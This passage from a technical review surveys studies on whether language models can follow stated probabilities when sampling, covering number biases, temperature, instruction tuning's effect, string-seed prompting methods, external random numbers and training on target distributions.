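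| GPT-4o | 75.0% | 0.0% | green, 54% | 3.0 cm |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 60.4% | 6.0% | green, 28% | 5.6 cm |
| Qwen3-32B | 29.3% | 27.1% | red, 39% | 3.9 cm |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 31.7% | 6.5% | green, 96% | 0.9 cm |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.8% | 42.9% | green, 55% | 1.5 cm |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.3% | 10.3% | red, 54% | 3.9 cm |

GPT-4o described too many men and Llama 4 Scout almost none, so the errors don't all follow a familiar stereotype. But every model made people's heights too similar. So did Qwen3.5-9B when Guo and colleagues ran the task, with a standard deviation of 6.2 cm. Women made up 77.8% of the people it described.

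Zhao and colleagues also tested each of the four requirements separately on five models. Only one of the 20 tests passed (DeepSeek-V3.2 on gender), so having to meet all four requirements at once doesn't explain the failure.

Even if a model got each share right, it could still get the combinations wrong. A set of prompts could have the right shares of women and red coats but put every red coat on a woman. Zhao and colleagues tested something similar by asking three models for pairs of numbers with a given correlation. When the models generated the pairs in batches, all three passed when the second number was tested alone, but failed when the researchers looked only at pairs whose first number was positive.

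### Favourite numbers and the order of options

Some of the errors come from models overusing particular numbers. In April 2026, Gu and colleagues reported tests with 1,024 independent calls each, mainly on Gemini and Qwen3 models. When asked to pick evenly from a set of numbers, the models chose 7, 42 and values near the middle of the range too often. With its reasoning turned off, Qwen3-8B answered 42 every time it had to choose a number from 1 to 100. On the bell curve, Qwen3-14B tended to give values about half a standard deviation to either side of the centre, although values near the centre should be the most common.

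Larger models failed too. The best result in the main comparison was Gemini 3 Pro's on the bell curve, but a perfect sampler would do that badly less than once in 10⁴¹ tests. This rules out bad luck, though the probability is so small partly because the sample was large.

A model's preference for one outcome can reverse the stated odds. When Arabi and colleagues described a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, gave heads a probability of 67.8%. A model that always answered tails would have been off by only half a percentage point. Larger models without special training for the task did no better on the study's wider set of distributions.

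An option's position in the prompt also affects how often models pick it, as Gu and colleagues found with their list of moves, and this can produce a correct overall share by accident. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) had models play matching pennies, a game in which one player wins by making the same choice as the other. When the prizes gave neither option an advantage, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each picked whichever option came first in the prompt in at least 348 of 360 replies. Foster had put each option first in half of the prompts, so the pooled share was near 50%. A tester who saw only that figure would think the models were mixing almost perfectly. However, the game prompt didn't ask for a particular probability, so these replies didn't break any instruction.

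### The small effect of temperature

Raising the temperature, which flattens the probabilities of the next token, does little to correct a model that always answers heads. Zhao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.2 to 1.2 on the 70% coin with independent calls. GPT-4o's distance from the target was 0.32 at the lowest setting and 0.21 at the highest, while Gemma 3 27B stayed at 0.32 throughout. At 1.2, GPT-4o also began to write unreadable text in some batches. Changing top-p, which discards unlikely tokens, never produced a pass in independent calls.

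Gu and colleagues raised the temperature further, first up to 2 and then up to 10. The answers became more even, but they still failed every test. At the extreme temperatures, the models often failed to put an answer in the required place.

Turning even the smallest lead that Jang and colleagues measured, 42 to 1, into 70/30 takes a temperature of about 4.4, which would make any reply longer than a word or two incoherent. Each target would also need a different temperature, and no temperature can turn a lead into an exact 50/50 split.

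Gu and colleagues changed one setting at a time and left the others at their recommended values, which included a limit of 20 candidate tokens. They might have seen a larger effect if they had removed that limit as well. Users can't change the temperature of many recent models, though. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, requested a temperature of 0 from 105 models through a service that forwards requests to many providers. The answers from 47 of them varied as much as before. These 47 included every Claude model and every GPT model from GPT-5 on.

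### Showing a model its earlier draws

A tester can also make separate calls and list all the earlier answers in each prompt. When Gu and colleagues did this with digits, the shares were fairly even, but Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to avoid recent answers, which left a slight negative correlation between draws one to ten apart. This resembles the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a number is less likely to come up again soon after it has appeared. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* describes the same tendency in other models trained to follow instructions, whose most common "random" sequence contains no repeats.

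With only the last digit in the prompt, the results were much worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly alternated between 7 and a low digit, 1 or 2. The correlation changed sign at every step, so the next digit was easy to guess from the current one. The model can use one previous digit to decide what to avoid, but not to work out the overall share of each digit.

Showing a model its full history of answers isn't a dependable fix either. It didn't help much with the bell curve, and it slows sampling because each call must wait for the previous one. Foster gave six newer models a fixed probability and a record of their own choices. Some alternated, some filled a quota, and some kept repeating the same choice. A model that fills a quota can hit the target exactly, but an opponent who notices the pattern can predict its later answers.

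### A patrol that an attacker can predict

Gu and colleagues calculated how much harm biased choices would do in a security setting. In each of 1,024 independent calls, they put the model in charge of patrolling four servers and told it to inspect one. They also told it that each server should have an equal chance, so that an attacker who adapts to the patrol can't exploit it.

An attack succeeds if the patrol is at a different server. The attacker's best plan is to strike the server that the patrol inspects least, so the success rate is

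1 − (share of inspections at the least-inspected server)

If inspections are spread evenly, each server gets 25% of them and the attacker succeeds 75% of the time. No patrol that inspects one server at a time can do better. The attacker's success rate was 96.6% against Gemini 3 Flash and 99.9% against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which each inspected one of the servers about once in 1,000 calls.

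The attacker's success rate depends only on the server inspected least often. A patrol that split its inspections evenly among three servers and never visited the fourth would allow 100% success, and so would one that always inspected the same server. A 99.9% success rate therefore doesn't mean that a model nearly always chose the same server. The calculation also assumes that the attacker knows each server's share of inspections. A real attacker would have to watch first, although a server that is almost never inspected should be easy to spot.

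### Models released during 2026

Guo and colleagues tested several models from early 2026, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked for single draws from five distributions, with five rounds of 200 independent calls for each. In all 25 combinations of model and distribution, the draws differed from the stated distribution by much more than chance would explain.

When asked for numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, Claude Opus 4.6 probably gave nearly the same number on almost every call. Its largest gap in cumulative share was 0.717 and its Wasserstein distance was 0.300. A model that answered 0.72 every time would get 0.72 and 0.298.

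Foster ran the most direct test of newer models in November 2026. The prompt offered two letters and told the model the probability with which to choose each. Foster tested nine probabilities, from 1% to 99%, using twelve versions of the prompt that varied the letters and their order. Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash each gave 120 replies per probability with reasoning turned on.

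Without a random number tool, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash always chose the more likely letter when the probabilities differed. GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely letter in 6 of 960 replies, while a perfect sampler would have chosen it about 166 times. Three open models, including Gemma 4 31B, also failed to follow the probabilities reliably.

These models would have looked excellent on a test with only lopsided targets, such as 99%. Haiku and Flash are their makers' smaller models, so larger ones might do better, although the large models Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed earlier in the year.

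Picking lottery numbers is a harder task because a perfect sampler should almost never repeat a combination. In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49, with 200 independent calls to each on 1 September 2026. With nearly 14 million possible combinations, 200 random ones would contain a repeat only about once in 700 tries.

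| System | Different tickets | Share of answers with the most common ticket |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 50.5% |
| Mistral Large | 24 | 26.6% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 30 | 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36 | 26.0% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 36 | 38.0% |
| Grok 4.5 | 93 | 22.5% |

The lowest number on every system's most common ticket was 7. For both Gemini 3.7 Flash and Grok 4.5, that ticket was 7, 14, 23, 31, 42 and 48.

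The prompt's wording made a large difference. Grok 4.5 gave its most common ticket in 8% of replies to a plain request for random numbers, and in 72% when the prompt asked for lottery numbers. The lottery prompt didn't contain the word "random", so its target is less clear than a stated probability, but the other three prompts also produced heavy repetition.

Żatuchin couldn't rule out that some providers had stored earlier answers and reused them. If a provider had always returned its first answer to each wording, its system would have produced at most four different tickets, one for each wording. Every system produced at least eight, so reuse can't fully explain the repetition, but it could have made some systems look more repetitive than they are.

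The widest survey of recent models is Parikh's census, which began in July 2026 and by October covered 105 models, including GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. Parikh prompted each model for one-word answers in 96 categories, eight times per category. "Oak" made up 95% of the answers for trees, while only 31% of people in an older survey named oak first. "Serendipity" made up 46% of the answers when the prompt was just to pick a word.

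The census shows that recent models still have strong default answers, which a stated probability would have to overcome. Reasoning seems to strengthen these defaults. Of 25 models that let the user turn reasoning off, 22 gave more conventional answers with it on. The census did not test whether models can follow a stated rate, such as saying "oak" in half of their replies, because "Name a tree" sets no target. A model that says "oak" eight times out of eight has followed the instruction, and eight calls would be too few to measure a rate in any case.

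## Why models can describe a distribution they do not follow

A model that fails to follow a stated probability can often describe it correctly. Jang and colleagues told GPT-4o to answer A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%, and sent the request 200 times. All 200 replies were A. When they asked it to describe the distribution in a single call, it gave 70% for A and 30% for B.

Misaki and Akiba earlier tested GPT-4o on an uneven two-way choice. The model's answers had a Jensen-Shannon divergence of 0.117 from the target in all ten sets of calls, which is the score a model would get by giving the same answer every time when asked for a 70/30 split.

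The instruction does affect the model's answers. GPT-4o also answered A 200 times out of 200 when the prompt gave no probabilities, but in the swap test, which gave B the 70%, all 200 replies were B. In another test, Jang and colleagues asked for 1 half the time, 5 half the time, and never 2, 3 or 4. GPT-4o answered 1 every time, so it avoided the excluded numbers but did not produce the even split.

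### Ten prompts for the same targets

Jang and colleagues then tried ten prompts on five targets: the 70/30 choice, a fair coin, an even choice among the numbers 1 to 5, and two uneven choices among five options. Eight prompts asked for one draw per call, and two asked for the whole distribution in one reply. The table gives the total variation distance (TV) from the target, averaged over all five.

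| What the prompt contained | Output | Mean TV |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | one draw | 0.52 |
| The model's measured shares over 200 runs, and a request to correct them | one draw | 0.47 |
| An apology for unclear instructions, and the target again | one draw | 0.48 |
| The measured shares and the target, described as another assistant's | one draw | 0.50 |
| A warning about always giving the same answer | one draw | 0.52 |
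| 20 example draws in the right proportions | one draw | 0.50 |
| Instructions to reason silently in four steps | one draw | 0.43 |
| A sampling procedure to write out | one draw | 0.48 |
| A request for 20 draws | a list | 0.03 |
| A request for the probabilities | percentages | 0.03 |

A model that always gave the most likely answer would average 0.54 on these targets, so GPT-4o did barely better with most prompts. The 0.03 for stated probabilities is about as low as this test can measure. A random number generator made 200 draws from the probabilities GPT-4o wrote, and 200 draws from the exact target would average about 0.04.

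The most informative failure was the written sampling procedure, in which GPT-4o had to pick a number between 0 and 1, then answer A if the number fell in the first 70% of the range and B otherwise. In 200 replies to the 70/30 request, it picked only numbers from 0.23 to 0.65. These all fall in A's part of the range, so GPT-4o followed the rule correctly and answered A every time. On the two targets with the most varied answers, its answer often didn't match the number it had written.

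GPT-4o seems to have composed its lists of 20 draws rather than sampled each item independently. Ten separate lists for the same target had their items in nearly the same order, which independent draws would not produce. Its coin lists also tended to alternate heads and tails. When Jang and colleagues cut the list to a single item, the distance from the target on the 70/30 choice went back up to 0.30. Writing a list therefore counts as describing the distribution, since the model can include the right number of each item when the whole list is in its context.

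### The gap between the top two tokens

The software makes the random draw, so a model can follow a 70/30 instruction just by giving A a probability of 0.7 when it answers. For this reason, *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* classifies the failure to follow such an instruction as miscalibration, meaning that the model's probabilities differ from the ones it should have.

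The size of the mismatch shows in the gap between the scores of the top two answers, which should be about 0.85 for a 70/30 split at temperature 1. If the gap is g and the temperature is T, the odds of A against B are

P(A) / P(B) = e^(g/T)

GPT-4o's gap was 14.75, which gives odds of about 2.5 million to 1 in favor of A at temperature 1, so we should expect 200 replies to all be A.

The same formula gives the temperature that would restore the 70/30 split. For a gap of 14,

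T = 14 / ln(0.7/0.3) = 14 / 0.847 ≈ 16.5

Correcting the measured gap of 14.75 would take a temperature of 17.4. OpenAI's interface allows at most 2, and at that setting the odds are still about 1,600 to 1.

Without any probabilities in the prompt, A led B by 6.50, and the 70/30 instruction more than doubled that lead. With one five-way target, the top two answers were tied until the prompt gave them probabilities of 40% and 30%, which widened the gap to more than 16. GPT-4o apparently treats the stated probabilities as evidence about which answer is right, and this makes it more certain.

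This also suggests why describing a distribution is so much easier than sampling from it. To write "A: 70%", a model needs to put nearly all its probability on the correct token at each step, because only one number is correct. To sample at that rate, it needs to put 70% of its probability on A when it answers. Training that concentrates a model's probability on fewer tokens could therefore improve its descriptions while moving its samples far from the stated rate.

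### What instruction tuning changes

Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their instruction-tuned versions on the same five targets, again with 200 calls for each. All three had a larger average distance from the targets after tuning.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

On all five targets, the tuned Qwen model scored exactly what a model would score by always giving the most likely answer. The base models weren't good samplers either, and all three failed both uneven five-way targets. In one clear exception, the tuned Llama model had a distance of only 0.02 on the 70/30 choice, while its base model had 0.15.

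OLMo-2, an open model, allows a finer comparison because its developer released a version from each stage of training. The average distance was 0.236 for the base model. It rose to 0.321 after training on example answers, to 0.411 after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and to 0.442 after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

Any further training might have had this effect, so Jang and colleagues also tested Qwen2.5-Coder, which is the Qwen2.5 base model trained on trillions more tokens, mostly code, without instruction tuning. Its distance was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203.

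One weakness of these comparisons is that the base models saw three worked examples in the prompt, while the tuned models got a plain request in their chat format. The difference in prompts could explain some of the difference in results. Jang and colleagues dealt with this by keeping the prompt fixed and changing only the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training:

weights = base + α × (tuned − base)

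Setting α = 0 gives the base model, α = 1 gives the tuned model, and α = 1.25 goes a quarter further in the same direction. For Qwen2.5, the distance rose from 0.198 at α = 0 to 0.459 at α = 1 and 0.519 at α = 1.25. For the first tuning stage of OLMo-2, it rose from 0.236 to 0.317 and then to 0.410. This is the best evidence that tuning causes part of the failure, because nothing else differed between the runs.

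Other researchers found a shift in the same direction by reading token probabilities. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, all 15 models that could be compared with their base versions picked random numbers from 1 to 30 less evenly than those versions did. Gemma 3 4B's distance from an even distribution rose from 0.135 to 0.966, almost the maximum possible, and it gave 17 a probability of almost 1. When Gu and colleagues asked for a digit from 0 to 9, the reasoning model OLMo3-7B-Think gave 3 a probability of 69%, while its base model gave no digit more than 14%.

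Tuning can change which number a model favours, rather than just strengthening the base model's preference. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, but the tuned version almost always picked 15. The tuned models also almost never picked multiples of 10, which the base models picked about as often as chance would predict. Perhaps the tuned models learned to pick a number that looks random, so a request for one random number has something like a best answer.

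These results leave the exact cause open. The OLMo-2 stages build on one another, so the rise at each stage doesn't show what that stage would do alone. Mistral's developer describes its tuning as supervised, without reinforcement learning from human feedback, so the effect doesn't require that method. Qwen2.5-Coder differs from the tuned Qwen model in both its data and its training objective, and the comparison can't separate their effects. Jang and colleagues had matched pairs only for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems.

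Not all training after the base stage has this effect. *Spectrum Tuning* (2025) presents a method for training models to cover a range of valid answers. Ordinary instruction tuning gave Gemma and Qwen models worse calibration than their base versions in all 10 comparisons, but models trained with the new method had the best calibration in 9 of 15.

### Copying or knowledge

Jang and colleagues call their result a split between what a model knows and what it does. But the prompt contains the numbers 70 and 30, so a model can describe the distribution by copying them. The swap test doesn't rule this out, because a model can find the larger of two numbers in a prompt without any knowledge of probability.

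A better test uses a distribution that the prompt doesn't contain. Jang and colleagues took 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, each with answers on a five-point scale, and compared GPT-4o's output with the real American responses. In one condition, they used a single call to ask for the share of people who would give each answer. In the other, they made 100 calls, each time describing a person by race, sex, age, education, income and party and asking for that person's answer. The distributions from the single call were on average 0.22 from the real ones, and the pooled answers from the 100 calls were 0.46 away.

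*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) provides baselines for judging these figures, although it used a different mix of questions. An even split across the answers scored 0.363, and people guessing how a group would respond scored 0.250 on two of the three question sets. A distance of 0.22 therefore probably reflects real knowledge of public opinion, and 0.46 is probably worse than assuming every answer is equally common.

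The distance was no better, at 0.484, when Jang and colleagues matched the simulated people to those who had actually answered each question, so simulating the wrong people does not seem to explain the gap. The problem was that the simulated people's answers hardly varied, whereas real people of the same age, income and party disagree with each other. In a separate test, GPT-4o answered 100 person-question pairs 50 times each, and for 57 of the pairs it gave the same answer every time.

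Still, a prompt that describes one person and asks for that person's opinion differs from the coin test because it doesn't ask for a random draw, so a fixed answer is reasonable. Meister and colleagues made a closer comparison by having the model represent the same group in each condition. GPT-4's written percentages were 0.229 from the real distribution, while its token probabilities for the answers were 0.550 away. A list of 30 simulated answers was 0.278 away, though even 30 random draws from the real distribution would miss by 0.115 on average.

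A model might have seen published survey results in training. It would then be describing the distribution from memory, which is still different from copying the prompt. Meister and colleagues also tested models on book preferences they had collected themselves from 346 people. Models matched these less well than they matched political opinions, so some of their success on well-known surveys may depend on familiarity with the material.

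Copying explains some results with small models. Arabi and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct named the type of distribution and its parameters correctly at least 90% of the time for five of six types. But when they asked it to write out the probability of each outcome, its lists had a median distance of 0.71 from the target, about as far off as its draws. The model could repeat the name of a distribution without being able to work out the probabilities it implied, so saying that it knew the distribution but couldn't follow it overstates what it knew.

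### Whether a model should be expected to randomize

The claim that models "cannot" sample is also doubtful. Developers train models to give their best answer, so on one view it is unreasonable to expect them to give their second-best answer three times in ten.

Always choosing the likelier option is the right policy for predicting an outcome, though not for sampling one. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, a player who always predicts heads is right 70% of the time, while a player who predicts heads in a random 70% of rounds is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). A model that has learned mostly from tasks with correct answers may treat a request to sample like a request to predict.

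The usual training rewards give it no reason to do otherwise. Suppose a grader reads one reply at a time and gives A a score of a and B a score of b. A model that answers A with probability p then has an expected score of

p × a + (1 − p) × b

If a is larger than b, the best p is 1. If the scores are equal, every p is equally good. No choice of a and b makes 0.7 the single best value, because a grader who sees only one reply can't judge the rate. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) likewise proves that when rewards depend only on correctness, any spread over the correct answers is optimal, including no spread. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the stronger argument that maximizing the average reward pushes a model toward one outcome. It proposes dividing each reward by the outcome's current probability, so that rare outcomes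 get larger rewards.

This view explains the evidence from Jang and colleagues fairly well. It predicts that the answer will follow the larger number in the swap test, that stating probabilities will widen the gap, and that each stage of tuning will tend to make the problem worse.

In some tasks, unpredictable choices serve the user better than one fixed answer. Gu and colleagues set up one such task, a server patrol, in which the models neglected some servers despite a request for equal chances. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Llama 3.1 play hide-and-seek against a program that could read their token probabilities. A player choosing evenly among the hiding places would win about 86% of rounds. The 70-billion-parameter base model won 75.5%, and the four tuned versions won between 31.0% and 53.1%.

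These games show that a fixed answer can be wrong, but they can't be used to distinguish a trained habit from a missing ability, because either would make a player predictable. Gu and colleagues found that models such as Qwen3-8B sample well when the prompt supplies a random number, but that doesn't settle the question either. Once the number is in the prompt, the request has one correct answer, and the models were trained to find correct answers.

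Misunderstanding the request is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because telling the model that someone is counting its replies helped only slightly. One of the ten prompts did this by reporting GPT-4o's shares over 200 runs, and the mean distance fell from 0.52 to 0.47.

Retraining is more informative. Arabi and colleagues rewarded a small model for giving whichever answers were too rare in a group of its replies. This removed 36% of the error beyond sampling noise on types of distribution the model had never seen in training. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues, 2026) reports that training 12 models on requests for random numbers typically cut the error on new types of distribution to between a half and a quarter of its original size. So nothing about language models in general prevents them from sampling better,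 and the evidence fits a lack of training better than an inability. But both teams trained specifically on sampling, so they may have taught a new skill rather than uncovered one that instruction tuning had suppressed.

Tuning the same base model twice on the same instructions could show whether models fail to follow a stated distribution because of what developers reward or because they lack the ability. One copy would get ordinary rewards for single replies. The other would also get a reward, whenever an instruction stated a probability, for matching it over a group of replies. Jang and colleagues propose rewards of this kind but did not test them. If the second copy learned to sample in games and tasks left out of its training, and still gave its best answer everywhere else, the cause would be what developers reward. If it improved only on the distributions it had practised, the cause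 would be a lack of ability.

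## Ways to bring a model closer to a stated rate

A model that answers heads on every call can't follow an instruction to give one answer 70% of the time unless something makes its answers vary between calls. The variation can come from text the model writes before answering, a random number that a program supplies, or training that changes the probabilities of the answers. To meet a ratio within a single response, the model can count and revise without any randomness.

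### Computing the choice from a random string

In October 2025, Misaki and Akiba proposed String Seed of Thought, a prompt that tells the model to write a random-looking string and then work out its choice from that string. The model picks the calculation itself, but the prompt tells it to use the whole string. For a request to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, the steps could be:

1. Write a string, such as k7#Qx.
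2. Add up the ASCII codes, the standard numbers for the characters: 107 + 55 + 35 + 81 + 120 = 398.
3. Divide by 10 and keep the remainder, which is 8.
4. Answer A if the remainder is 0 to 6 and B if it is 7 to 9. Here the answer is B.

If the ten remainders are equally likely, the model answers A 70% of the time.

The randomness still comes from token sampling. Sampling hardly matters when A is a million times as likely as B, but many characters are plausible at each point in a string of gibberish, so separate calls produce different strings. Greedy decoding would produce the same string, and therefore the same answer, on every call.

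Summing the codes of many characters also reduces the effect of their biases. Suppose a model flips a fair coin by answering heads when the sum is odd, and each character independently has a 70% chance of an odd code. With one character, the share of heads is 20 points too high. With n characters, it differs from 50% by 0.5 × 0.4ⁿ, which is 1.3 points for four characters and less than 0.0001 points for 16.

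Misaki and Akiba prove a general version of this result. If the characters are independent and their remainders aren't too uneven (a total variation distance below one half from an even spread), the error due to the string shrinks towards zero as the string gets longer. They also prove a theorem for characters that depend on the ones before them, as in real model output, provided every character always keeps some minimum probability. This theorem requires a more elaborate calculation, using a hash function (a rule that turns a string into a number) picked at random from a suitable family. Both theorems include a separate term for the noise in a finite number of calls and assume that the arithmetic is correct.

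The table gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence from the target for five models, averaged over ten sets of 100 calls. The uneven coin should land heads 30% of the time. In the nine-way choice, one option has a probability of 36% and the others have 8% each.

| Model | Fair coin, plain | Fair coin, string | 30/70 coin, plain | 30/70 coin, string | Nine options, plain | Nine options, string |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
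| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.0060 | 0.0029 | 0.111 | 0.0035 | 0.297 | 0.045 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0156 | 0.0044 | 0.117 | 0.0096 | 0.290 | 0.034 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.0033 | 0.0009 | 0.086 | 0.0131 | 0.062 | 0.019 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.0024 | 0.0034 | 0.110 | 0.0025 | 0.261 | 0.011 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0361 | 0.0030 | 0.070 | 0.0015 | 0.138 | 0.018 |
| *Random number generator* | – | 0.0019 | – | 0.0019 | – | 0.014 |

On the uneven coin, DeepSeek-R1 improved from 0.070 to 0.0015, which is about as good as a random number generator. GPT-4o also improved a lot, but its total variation distance was still 0.108, compared with 0.040 for the generator.

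The only result that got worse was QwQ-32B's on the fair coin. The change is small next to the variation between sets of calls, but Misaki and Akiba found a real fault in how the model replied. In 947 of the 1,000 replies they checked, the string began with the digit 7. This does no harm if the model uses the whole string, but in 50 replies it used only the first character. In 45 of those the string began with 7, and the model answered tails 43 times. This moved the overall share by about two percentage points.

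Strings can be too short or too long. On the nine-way choice, DeepSeek-R1's total variation distance was 0.45 with 8 characters, 0.14 with 24 and 0.26 with 128. Short strings don't vary enough, and Misaki and Akiba attribute the worse results with long ones to arithmetic errors. Small models can do worse with the method than without it. Qwen3-1.7B's divergence rose from 0.021 to 0.107 on the fair coin, although it fell on the uneven coin.

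Jang and colleagues' written sampling procedure failed on GPT-4o, which seems to conflict with these results, but their procedure had the model make up a number between 0 and 1 instead of a string. GPT-4o's numbers varied too little to change the answer. Even with no other task, they clustered around 0.55 with a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with 0.29 for an even spread. With a string, changing one character usually changes the remainder, so even fairly similar strings can give different answers.

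The prompts and targets also differed between the two studies. But Misaki and Akiba also requested written reasoning in their plain prompt, so the reasoning alone can't explain their improvement.

### Comparing two strings to cancel bias

Strings from newer models are still far from random. Guo and colleagues asked six models from 2026 for strings of 16 characters, 1,000 from each. Kimi-K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 printable characters, and Claude Opus 4.6 used 68. In another test, Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly began its strings with "K7mP9xQ2".

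Dual-Seed Comparison, a method published in August 2026, has the model write two strings, shuffle each one, and compare them position by position. The model writes 1 if the first string's character has the higher character code and 0 otherwise. If the shuffled strings are k7#Q and M2x@, the comparisons give 1, 1, 0 and 1. Read as a binary number, 1101 is 13, and dividing by 16, the number of possible results, gives 0.8125. For a 70/30 choice between A and B, the model would answer B because 0.8125 is above 0.7.

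If the model overuses certain characters, it overuses them in both strings, so neither string has an advantage. The chance of a 1 is

P(1) = (1 − P(tie)) / 2

where a tie means that both strings have the same character in that position. If ties occur 4% of the time, the chance of a 1 is 48%, however uneven the character frequencies are. This holds only if the two strings are independent, which is doubtful because the model writes the second with the first in its context.

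Guo and colleagues tested the method on five models and five continuous distributions, with 200 calls per test. Its Kolmogorov-Smirnov gap was smaller than those of both the plain request and String Seed of Thought in 24 of 25 cases. For numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, Claude Opus 4.6 had a gap of 0.717 with the plain request, 0.241 with one string and 0.141 with two. A perfect sampler would average about 0.06. The method's average gap was small enough to pass the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test at the 5% level in only 12 of the 25 cases.

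The single string did surprisingly badly here. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was worse than the plain request on four of the five distributions. String Seed of Thought was designed mainly for choosing among listed options, and even Misaki and Akiba found only modest gains on continuous distributions. Guo and colleagues also fixed the string length at 16, below the 24 that worked best for DeepSeek-R1. Their result is weak evidence against using one string for a coin flip.

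They also checked each step of the calculation. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the correct sequence of ones and zeros in only 69% to 84% of replies, and MiniMax-M2.5 in 6% to 24%. Yet when a program redid the calculation from Claude's shuffled strings, the gap for evenly spread numbers was 0.137, almost the same as before. Errors that don't favour any particular answer leave the shares nearly unchanged, but an error that does can widen the gap, as in one of the harder conversions, where Claude's last step raised it from 0.120 to 0.216.

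The strings were the larger problem. Without the shuffle, Claude's gap was 0.342, and with strings from a random number generator it was 0.055.

A simplified version of the method worked well on exam questions. With a plain request, Qwen3.5-9B put 63.9% of correct answers at C. This fell to 37.6% with one string, and with two strings all four positions were between 24% and 27%. However, every draw requires a much longer reply.

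### Randomness from outside the model

A program can put a fresh random number in each prompt for the model to convert into a choice. In an example from Gu and colleagues, the prompt contains the number 0.6394 and an instruction to pick one of seven colours with equal probability. The model divides the range from 0 to 1 into seven equal parts, finds that the number lies in the fifth, and answers with the fifth colour, purple.

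Whether this works depends on the model's size and how hard the conversion is. Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters passed a chi-square test on the digits 0 to 9, and the two smaller ones failed. The models from 4 to 32 billion parameters had identical test results, presumably because each converted the same supplied numbers correctly. The bell curve needs a harder formula, and only models with at least 8 billion parameters passed.

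Supplying a random string instead of a number also works. Misaki and Akiba found that this brought DeepSeek-R1's choices closer to the stated rate, though strings the model wrote itself did slightly better on uneven targets. They suggest that a model writes strings that are easy for it to calculate with.

Gu and colleagues also gave models the code of a random number generator and a starting value, called a seed, and had them work through the code without running it. Qwen3-8B got the right digit 97.5% of the time. But when the models had to choose their own seeds, they favoured certain values and the bias returned.

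Calling a real random number generator avoids the hand calculation, but it can also fail. The software that Gu and colleagues used kept returning the same values, which they fixed by telling the model to seed the generator, for example with the current time. Gemini 3 Pro did so reliably, while Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the seeding line. Calls made at almost the same moment could still produce certain numbers too often. Gu and colleagues recommend a generator that keeps its state between calls, which would be safer.

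Models can also misuse the tool. When Misaki and Akiba gave DeepSeek-R1 functions for generating random numbers and strings, it often got the function names or arguments wrong. They tested a version from May 2025, so newer models may do much better.

A program can also make the draw, with the model only stating the probabilities. GPT-4o's stated probabilities were almost exact in the tests by Jang and colleagues, so draws from them would follow the target closely. If the user has already written "70% A", the program can use that number directly. For the exam questions, the simplest solution is probably for a program to pick a letter at random and tell the model to put the correct answer there.

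Having the model state the distribution is more useful when the user hasn't given one, as in the survey experiment by Jang and colleagues. But the model must be able to work out the probabilities, and the possible answers must be few enough to list. Baldelli and colleagues point to requests such as "tell me a random city", where nobody has written down the options or their probabilities.

A program could instead ask the model for a list of draws and pick one at random. This works if the list contains each outcome in the right proportion, as GPT-4o's lists of 20 did. *Failure to Mix* (2025), which tested a coin with a 48% target, suggests that this method may not work in general, and that taking the last item of a long list may not either.

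Varying the prompt is another way to bring in outside randomness. Misaki and Akiba tried 50 rewordings of the prompt with the options in random order. This worked well for even choices, because a model that always picks the first option then picks each one equally often, but less well for uneven choices, because shuffling the options doesn't produce a 70/30 split. In the survey experiment, Jang and colleagues varied the question's wording and the order of the answers between simulated people, which cut the distance from real opinion by 21%. The procedure isn't designed to match the true distribution, so it is better suited to adding variety than to hitting a stated rate.

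### Training on target distributions

Training can change the answer probabilities directly, so the user needs no special prompt. Assigning credit to single replies is difficult, though, because only a group of replies can match a rate. GRPO calculates each reply's advantage by comparing its score with the group's average, so giving every reply in a group the same score makes all the advantages zero.

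Arabi and colleagues therefore reward each reply according to how common its answer is among the others:

reward = 2 × (target probability − share among the other replies)

Suppose the target is 70% heads and a group of 64 replies has 60 heads and 4 tails. For each heads reply, 59 of the other 63 are also heads, so the reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.94), or about −0.47. For each tails reply, the reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0.05), or about 0.50. After GRPO subtracts the group's average of −0.41, heads has an advantage of −0.06 and tails has 0.92, so training makes tails more likely. As the shares approach 70/30, the rewards shrink towards zero.

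Training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct this way took about one hour on a single graphics processor. The table shows the model's median error on types of distribution absent from the training data, measured as total variation distance beyond sampling noise. MMLU is a test of general knowledge.

| Method | Error | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.589 | 58.4% | 51.2% |
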